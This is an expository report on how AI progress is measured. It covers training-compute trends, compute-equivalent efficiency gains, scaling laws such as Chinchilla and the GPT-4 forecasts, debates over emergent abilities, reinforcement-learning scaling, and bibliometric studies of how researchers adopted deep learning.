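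METR's November 2026 tests included work that a program cannot easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The faster trend is therefore well established for checkable tasks, but there is much less evidence of it for other tasks.

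Some changes of approach barely register in benchmark records. The translation networks of 2014 had not yet beaten the best phrase-based system, and InstructGPT's advantage showed up in human ratings.

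## Measurements of computing power and tests of old methods against new

A better score can come from a better method or from more computing. In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), OpenAI estimated training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for well-known results since 2012. Training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

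Such estimates are rough, but they can be checked. AlexNet trained for about 5.5 days on two graphics cards, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. If the cards ran at a third of their top speed, the total was about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Counting the operations in the network's design gives a similar total, 4.7 × 10¹⁷.

The figure for AlphaGo Zero is much less certain. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) used a value equal to about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, which matches the 300,000-fold rise. Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, which would make the rise about 1,400-fold. But the evidence for rapid early growth does not depend on this figure. By Epoch's estimates, the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 used about 4,000 times as much computing as AlexNet, a doubling every 3.3 months.

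Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, counted many more models than OpenAI had and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. OpenAI had picked results that used a lot of computing for their time, so its trend followed the top of the range. Epoch AI has extended the 2022 data set, and its 2025 figures still show compute for notable models doubling about every six months. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026) gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

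### Compute growth through the changes of paradigm

The size of the largest training run grew unevenly. In Epoch's table it rose about twelvefold a year from AlexNet to the Lee Sedol match, but by only a third in the 20 months after Google's translation system of September 2016. It grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. If OpenAI's higher figure for AlphaGo Zero were used, the pause would come later, because GPT-3 would have used only twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero did two and a half years earlier. Carey argued in 2018 that the early trend could not last, because a single training run would cost $200 billion within five or six years.

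These changes of pace do not coincide closely with the changes of paradigm. For example, the first reasoning models appeared during the steady growth after 2020. The next table compares each landmark system with the largest earlier run that Epoch lists.

| System | Date | Operations | Largest earlier run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Sept 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 0.8 |
| Translation with attention | Sept 2014 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.5 |
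| Translation with two LSTMs | Sept 2014 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 4.7 |
| AlphaGo (Fan Hui match) | Oct 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 0.001 |
| GPT | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 0.002 |
| BERT, large version | Oct 2018 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 0.03 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 |
| InstructGPT | Jan 2022 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.16 |
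| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.08 |

Individual entries could be wrong by a large factor. OpenAI's estimate for the LSTM translation network is about a seventh of Epoch's, which would put that system below the largest earlier run too. But the Transformer, GPT and BERT are so far below the record that errors of this size would still leave them below it. Anyone who watched only the biggest training runs would have missed the start of pretraining. The large pretraining runs came later, when GPT-3 used about 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT had two years before.

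### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare methods, researchers ask how many times as much computing the old method would need to reach the same score as the new one. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs C operations and the new one needs C′, the gain is C / C′. Here is an invented example, with computing in arbitrary units.

| Score | Old method needs | New method needs | Gain |
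|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 60% | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 70% | 1,000 | 80 | 12.5 |

The new method is the same in every row, but its gain depends on the score chosen. If the old method could never reach 80%, the gain at that score would be undefined.

In an early estimate from image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times as much computing in 2012 as in 2019, an efficiency improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Efficiency improved faster on other tasks, over shorter periods. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the Transformer surpassed the 2014 LSTM translation network with 61 times less computing, and one year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero reached its level with eight times less.

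For language, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of past systems. They found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates differ widely. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, collects several, including those by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

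| Estimate | Stage of training | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20 | 2 to 200 |

All of these estimates use models that companies happened to release, so a few odd cases can distort them. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computing. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. Whitfill objected that the 2024 study falsely assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Ho called the objection potentially devastating but still guesses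 that efficiency, counting every stage of training, grows tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

### Recurrent networks against Transformers

Retraining the old method under the same conditions as the new one avoids some of these problems, but the comparison has to cover several sizes. The Transformer paper's table of translation results has only one or two versions of each system, so it doesn't show how much computing an older network would have needed to match the Transformer's score. Estimates of the speed-up based on this table range from none to more than 300-fold, depending on which systems one compares and how one adjusts for their different scores, and they differ greatly between German and French.

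Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as the Transformers, but fell behind further in because they made little use of text more than about 100 tokens back.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to try to explain the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time. In a small Transformer, they varied the non-linear function, the encoding of word order, the rescaling of values between layers, the step-size schedule, and the version of gradient descent. Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would have made a modern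 Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

They then trained three designs at many sizes, up to 29 million weights: an LSTM, a modern Transformer, and a Transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017. The gap between the two Transformers stayed about the same at every size, while the LSTM fell further behind as the models grew. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly easy target, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computing multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

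Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which is the 2023 level on the trend for notable models but far below what GPT-4 used. At that level, they attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, a factor of 3.7 to a 2022 correction in how developers divided computing between model size and training text, and a factor of 2.6 to everything else they included. These multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. The earlier study's figure was 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, though better data could account for some of it.

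The extrapolation is very long, since the largest experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of those 1.3 × 10²² operations. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have performed better with other settings. An earlier guide recommended dropout, but the network did considerably better on web text without it, and nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs as researchers have with Transformers. The finding that the gap widens with scale is therefore more reliable than any particular figure for 2023.

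When a new method's advantage over an old one grows with computing power, the new method is hard to recognise early because its advantage looks modest in small experiments. The yearly rate of progress also depends on which method is used for comparison. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a company keeps one Transformer design and trains it with more computing every year. Its efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against another kind of Transformer.

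### How much of the gain comes from data

Ho also found the high estimates of progress puzzling because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, are too similar to make them believable. The two models are almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make the later one about a million times more efficient. Besides the effect of scale, Ho explains the estimates by better training data, following Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers now filter web text heavily and add text written by stronger models.

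Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied, these would make 44-fold, but using both gave only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

The test used small models and ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room for lower-quality text and need a lot of it. They also left out text written by other models and private data from human experts. Their result is good evidence that estimates of "algorithmic progress" include a lot of progress in data, though data's share could be quite different for frontier models.

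### Byrnes's objections

Three well-known estimates put efficiency progress at three- or fourfold a year: the 2024 study, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a separate study of falling prices. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that the estimates agree by coincidence, because they measure different things. The price study measures the cost of running models, which falls mostly because developers train small models on the outputs of better large ones.

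Byrnes relies on Gundlach and colleagues' result in assessing the 2024 study. If researchers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger, the study's method could record years of further algorithmic progress even though the algorithms had not changed. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core method since the Transformer, excluding the 2022 correction, probably total less than tenfold.

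Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. Amodei might count this recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but adding that gain to the growth in computing would count the same chips twice.

Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop could come from multiplying a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. The split is a guess and shows only that the account is possible.

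One reader objected that Amodei had estimated the current rate, not an average over seven years. Another listed about 15 recent techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A member of that team replied that their study stopped in the first half of 2023. A third reader argued that the 2024 data should in principle separate the effect of time from that of computing power, because they include models of different dates and sizes, although date and computing power are so closely correlated that the results are noisy.

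Ho's article appeared soon after Byrnes's and is the closest thing to a reply from Epoch. Ho accepts that scale-dependent gains made the earlier estimates misleading, but keeps the much higher guess of tenfold because that figure includes gains from better data and training after pretraining. Byrnes also considers both important but does not count them as improvements to the core learning method, so much of the disagreement is about what to include.

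### The gain from early reasoning models

Epoch AI applied the same measure to reasoning models in 2025. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's conventional models to their pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the curve implied that GPT-4o, the probable starting point for o1, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1's score. Comparisons on two mathematics tests, and between two versions of Anthropic's Claude, gave multiples from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

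Part of this gain comes from reasoning models writing much more before they answer. Claude produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens in its extended mode, and the training and the longer output contributed about equally to its gain. The estimate also depends on Epoch having paired the right models, which it may not have done for OpenAI's o3. The curve doesn't account for other improvements in pretraining, so the true gain could be larger.

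The benefit also varied by task. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models were hardly better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. The largest gains came in mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

A tenfold gain is large but not out of proportion to ordinary growth. Training compute rises fivefold a year, so it grows tenfold in about 17 months. If methods also improve threefold a year, the combined growth takes about ten months, close to the nine-month jump that reasoning models made on Epoch's capabilities index. The agreement may be partly luck, because estimates of the gain range from 1 to 100 times.

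### Effects that equal computing hides

A compute-equivalent gain can only be calculated between two methods that do the same task. The measure works for the change from LSTMs to Transformers, but no amount of extra computing would enable an ImageNet classifier to translate text. Most of the shifts since 2011 changed the task or the training signal, so the measure has no clear meaning for them.

Even where it applies, counting operations misses part of a design's value. It does not include the time that recurrent networks lose by leaving much of a graphics processor idle. Patel and Han argue that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, by preventing crashes, memory shortages and unstable training. Such changes show almost no benefit in a test on small models.

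It is harder still to determine how much a new method increased investment in computing. Experiments that give the old and new methods the same amount of computing can't measure this effect. Companies probably would not have paid for the 17,000-fold increase between GPT and GPT-3 if larger models had stopped improving, as researchers feared large LSTMs would. That increase is counted in statistics on past models as growth in computing, although the Transformer may have caused much of it. Measuring the Transformer's full effect would require knowing what companies would have built without it, which can't be learned from training runs.

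## Scaling laws and what can be predicted within one paradigm

Developers can often estimate how good a large model will be before they pay to train it. They fit a scaling law to small training runs and extend the formula to the large one. At the Chinese company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger shares of the same data, using about 50 years of graphics-processor time. In translation, next-word prediction, image recognition and speech recognition, the error followed a power law:

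error = α × m^(−β)

Here m is the number of training examples, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. For speech, β was 0.299, so doubling the data cut the error by 19%. For next-word prediction, β was 0.066, and doubling the data cut the error by 4.5%. The law failed for very small data sets. Image networks trained on fewer than about 25 images per class, for example, did no better than guessing.

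Better network designs lowered α but left β almost unchanged. Hestness and colleagues therefore suggested comparing designs on small data sets, since the better one should keep the same relative lead on large ones. But their language models were all recurrent networks, and this would have been poor advice for judging the Transformer, then six months old. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale.

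### Model size against training text

In their 2020 paper comparing LSTMs with Transformers, Kaplan and colleagues found similar power laws for Transformers, some of them holding over a more than ten-million-fold range. Doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 5%, while changing the network's shape at a fixed size usually affected the loss by only a few percent. They also calculated that a developer with ten times as much computing should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly followed this advice. Models grew from GPT-3's 175 billion weights to 530 billion within two years, but developers still trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

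*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) concluded from more than 400 training runs that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, each about 3.2-fold for ten times the computing. The paper gave two main reasons why its answer differed from the 2020 team's. First, the 2020 team used the same schedule in every run for gradually reducing the size of the steps in gradient descent, and treated the loss partway through a run as the result of a shorter run. The steps were still large at that point, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule of their own. Smaller models trained for longer therefore seemed best for small budgets, which exaggerated how fast the best model size grows with the budget. Second, many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million weights, while most of the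 2022 models had over 500 million, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

The 2022 formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/D^β the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

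*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies them to two DeepMind models that used about the same amount of compute.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | E | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
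| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Chinchilla, which DeepMind built to test the new advice, was a quarter of the size but had a lower predicted loss. It also scored higher on the MMLU exam questions, with 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. This was only one comparison at large scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted which model would be better.

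Besiroglu and colleagues found a mistake in how the 2022 team had fitted the formula. They recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula to them. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla used 20 and the 2022 paper's two other methods also gave about 20. The stated uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published constants had made the fit worse. The corrected constants give about 20 tokens per weight, so the practical advice did not change.

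That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train small models on far more text than this because small models are cheaper to run. Researchers are still revising the formula. In one set of runs, a version in *Skaling* (2026) had about a third of the original's error when extended to larger models, but was hardly better on the longest extrapolations.

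### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used a scaling law to predict the model's final loss on a private collection of computer code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is final loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was highly accurate.

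OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the computing. It used the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem:

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

A problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts contributes 4.6 to the average, and one it solves in half of attempts contributes 0.7. A small model's rare successes can therefore reveal a trend that barely shows in its ordinary score. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

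These are strong results, because few forecasts in the field cover a thousandfold increase in any quantity. But OpenAI published the predictions only alongside the outcomes, and the method works only for problems that the small models can sometimes solve. The company also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On the Hindsight Neglect test, for example, its earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

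### Emergent abilities

A smooth fall in loss does not always bring a smooth rise in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute scored far higher.

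Another of their examples is WiC, the word-meaning test that GPT-3 had failed, perhaps because it read only from left to right. Greater scale later raised the score above chance, although the problem had seemed to need a different design. Google's PaLM achieved this with three times as many weights as GPT-3, while still reading from left to right.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

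| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.80 barely affects the exact-match score, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 makes the score more than five times as high. A model with 0.50 accuracy per token would probably score zero on a 100-question test, as if it had no ability. Real tokens are not independent, but the pattern is similar.

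Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring an exact answer, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, at most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring rules produced any emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable scoring rule. They did not claim that real emergence is impossible.

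Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, so partial credit for 37 would be of little use. Wei had also seen no substantial evidence that smoother scores could predict when the exact score would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly argued in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the abilities remain unpredictable if nobody can tell which scores will jump, or when.

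Experiments have also found thresholds that do not depend on the scoring rule alone. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of text and compared their test scores with their loss. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The exam questions showed the same threshold when measured by the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which is a continuous measure. The Brier score, another continuous measure, began to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this need not mean greater skill. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also found emergence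 on MMLU with both continuous and all-or-nothing measures.

The scoring rule therefore explains the arithmetic cases well but probably not all the others. Predicting an ability depends most on whether small models show any measurable sign of it. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast partly met Wei's challenge by predicting success on complete programs from a smoother measure. But this method fails if every small model performs at chance, because there is no trend to extrapolate.

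### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 35% and no other option more than 30%, so it gets the question right. If a larger model gives the correct option 40% but a wrong one 45%, it gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than the small model did.

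*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published attempts to predict task scores from pretraining loss. The scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

More flexible methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict a model's future scores from the model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families it was not trained on. It is useful for planning a training run, though it still needs early scores to extrapolate from.

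### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on language models had no comparable scaling law until 2025. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to develop one. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of unseen mathematics problems that a model solved:

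R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the amount of computing needed for half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. Suppose R₀ is 0.30, A is 0.60, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 processor-hours. The pass rate is then 0.45 after 10,000 hours, 0.55 after 50,000 and 0.57 after 100,000, so the second 50,000 hours add only about 0.02.

For a model with 8 billion weights, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. The curve's ceiling depended on the training recipe, and some recipes that led early fell behind later. Even a technical change, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

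A forecast over a doubling of compute covers a far smaller range than OpenAI's, which covered a factor of 10,000. Khatri and colleagues note that the compute used for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, so a forecast that holds for a doubling does not extend to the next model.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the existing results almost perfectly. Their forecasts for up to twice as much compute were reliable in mathematics but less so in programming and planning. Forecasts further ahead must eventually diverge, because only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling.

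Forecasts can reach further in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted the results of training runs up to 100 times larger in two computer games and found Elo ratings much easier to predict than the games' own scores.

### What a fitted curve leaves out

The constants in a scaling law apply only to one method and one source of data. Khatri and colleagues state their formula for a "fixed model and training data." The same limit applies to pretraining. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained on different text with the same amount of compute can score differently on tasks. A developer who switches to better text has to fit the curve again.

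A curve for one method also cannot show when another method will overtake it. In this invented example, the old method's loss is 3.0 × C^(−0.05) and the new method's is 3.6 × C^(−0.07).

| Computing (C) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.61 |
| 10,000 | 1.893 | 1.889 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.37 |

The new method does worse than the old one in every small experiment but overtakes it at about 9,100 units of computing. Researchers couldn't predict this from the old method's curve alone, even though that curve is accurate throughout. If they have both methods, they can fit a curve to each and estimate where the curves cross. They can't do that for a method nobody has invented, and Hestness and colleagues wrote in 2017 that new designs "often depend on unreliable epiphany".

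A new paradigm can also improve something that the old curve does not measure. OpenAI used a scaling curve to predict GPT-4's loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next token. Even a perfect forecast of that loss would not have predicted o1's large gain on the AIME math exam after reinforcement learning.

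## Paper counts, citations and interviews on how researchers changed course

Researchers' papers show when they took up a new method. Hao (2019), a journalist at MIT Technology Review, downloaded every abstract in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a free online archive of papers, up to 18 November 2018. The resulting article, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracks how often certain words appeared each year.

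Three trends stood out. Around 2000, researchers moved from hand-written rules to machine learning. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew most. From the early 2010s, neural networks overtook other ways of learning from data, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks. In the last few years of the count, mentions of reinforcement learning rose quickly. Hao linked the rise to AlphaGo's victory over the "world champion" in October 2015, though its opponent that month was the European champion.

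Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that a different technique had dominated each decade. He said the pattern should continue in the 2020s, so the era of deep learning might soon end.

The deep learning era had not ended by December 2026. *From inference to prediction* (2026), which tracks methods across the sciences, finds that deep learning papers have grown faster than total scientific output since 2015 in all four broad domains it covers. The pattern behind the forecast was also weak, because it had only six entries and their dates are debatable. For example, Domingos assigns support vector machines to the 2000s, while Koch and Peterson date their rise to the mid-1990s.

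Hao's article also missed the shift to pretraining, which had already begun. GPT and BERT came out before the article's cut-off date, but it does not mention pretraining. Reinforcement learning did become central again, but as further training for language models, and nobody could have inferred that role from a rising count of the words "reinforcement learning".

### Why word counts lag or mislead

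Most papers on a method appear after the result that made it popular. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing between November 2022 and May 2023. Many described a cycle in which, after a key paper, a wave of others apply its method to one task after another, which one interviewee called "picking the low-hanging fruit". When the easy gains run out, researchers turn to the method's flaws and to new designs. Counts of a method's name in papers therefore rise fastest during the easy applications and show little about the few people exploring something else.

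Interviewees disagreed about where the field was in the cycle. Some thought training larger pretrained models was a reliable method that would stop yielding progress, as earlier methods had. A minority thought scaling was now producing new abilities.

Counts can mislead in other ways. Suppose 500 papers a year use a method while the field grows from 5,000 to 20,000 papers a year. The method's share falls from 10% to 2.5%, although nobody has abandoned it. Authors may mention a method in an abstract only as a rival to their own, and they may stop naming a method once everyone uses it. The archive also has separate sections for language, vision and machine learning, so a count of one section misses much of the field.

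### Researchers' careers after 2012

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li studied 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there until 2022. A language model compared each researcher's papers in a given year with that person's earlier ones to produce a persistence score from 0 to 100, which averaged 41. To measure impact, the team ranked each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year.

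The study's main model compares each researcher with the same person in other years, adjusting for general trends, previous results and co-authors. Before the shift, persisting with old work had no clear link with citation impact. From 2013, a persistence score 10 points higher was associated with a citation impact 1.77 percentile points lower and about 0.28 more papers a year.

The citation penalty for researchers who kept their existing approach was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and reached about 2.8 percentile points by 2022. Researchers who looked only at their citations would have had little reason to switch in the first three years after AlexNet.

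These effects are modest. The fullest model accounts for only about 3% of the variation in impact. Bao and colleagues also matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. The more persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year than their matches, but the difference in impact was about one percentile point and could have been due to chance.

The persistence score also doesn't measure which way a researcher moved. Someone who left support vector machines for neural networks gets a low score, and so does someone who left neural networks for another subject. Researchers whose earlier work was already close to deep learning had less need to move, and they published more after 2013.

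Bao and colleagues conclude that the shift created openings for people with less invested in the old methods. Their evidence is stronger when investment is measured by output than by prestige. One extra paper in the previous year was associated with 3.2 more points of persistence, while a rise from the bottom of the citation ranking to the top was associated with 1.5. The model compares each researcher with themselves across years, so the results are mainly evidence that researchers changed less after productive years. They are weaker evidence that prolific researchers changed less than others.

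It is also unclear whether moving caused the extra citations. The people who moved furthest may have had skills that transferred unusually well. The conferences' topics also converged with those of ICLR, a conference that deep learning researchers founded in 2013. Bao and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the penalty to the popularity of topics, but cannot separate reviewers' new preferences from real differences in quality.

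### How funders made benchmarks the judge

Shared tests are older than the DARPA contests that made them standard. In the early 1960s, two Bell Labs researchers collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people (Orr and Kang, 2024, *AI as a Sport*). One of them, Highleyman, later offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy got only 19.6% right when the Bell Labs pair tested it on their data.

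Koch and Peterson used 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers to reconstruct what came next. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest on recordings new to the entrants. The team with the most accurate system would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. A statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical model won clearly.

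Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled the dispute. The share of words transcribed correctly was a crude measure, but both sides could check it. Researchers complained that the contests were like being back in first grade. According to Orr and Kang, the same researchers were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some laboratories joined without DARPA funding.

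By 2012 benchmarks gave neural network researchers a way to win over people who disliked the approach. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says that without benchmarks its acceptance might have taken many more years. Koch and Peterson's publication data fit this account, since work on deep learning surged in 2013, just after the ImageNet result.

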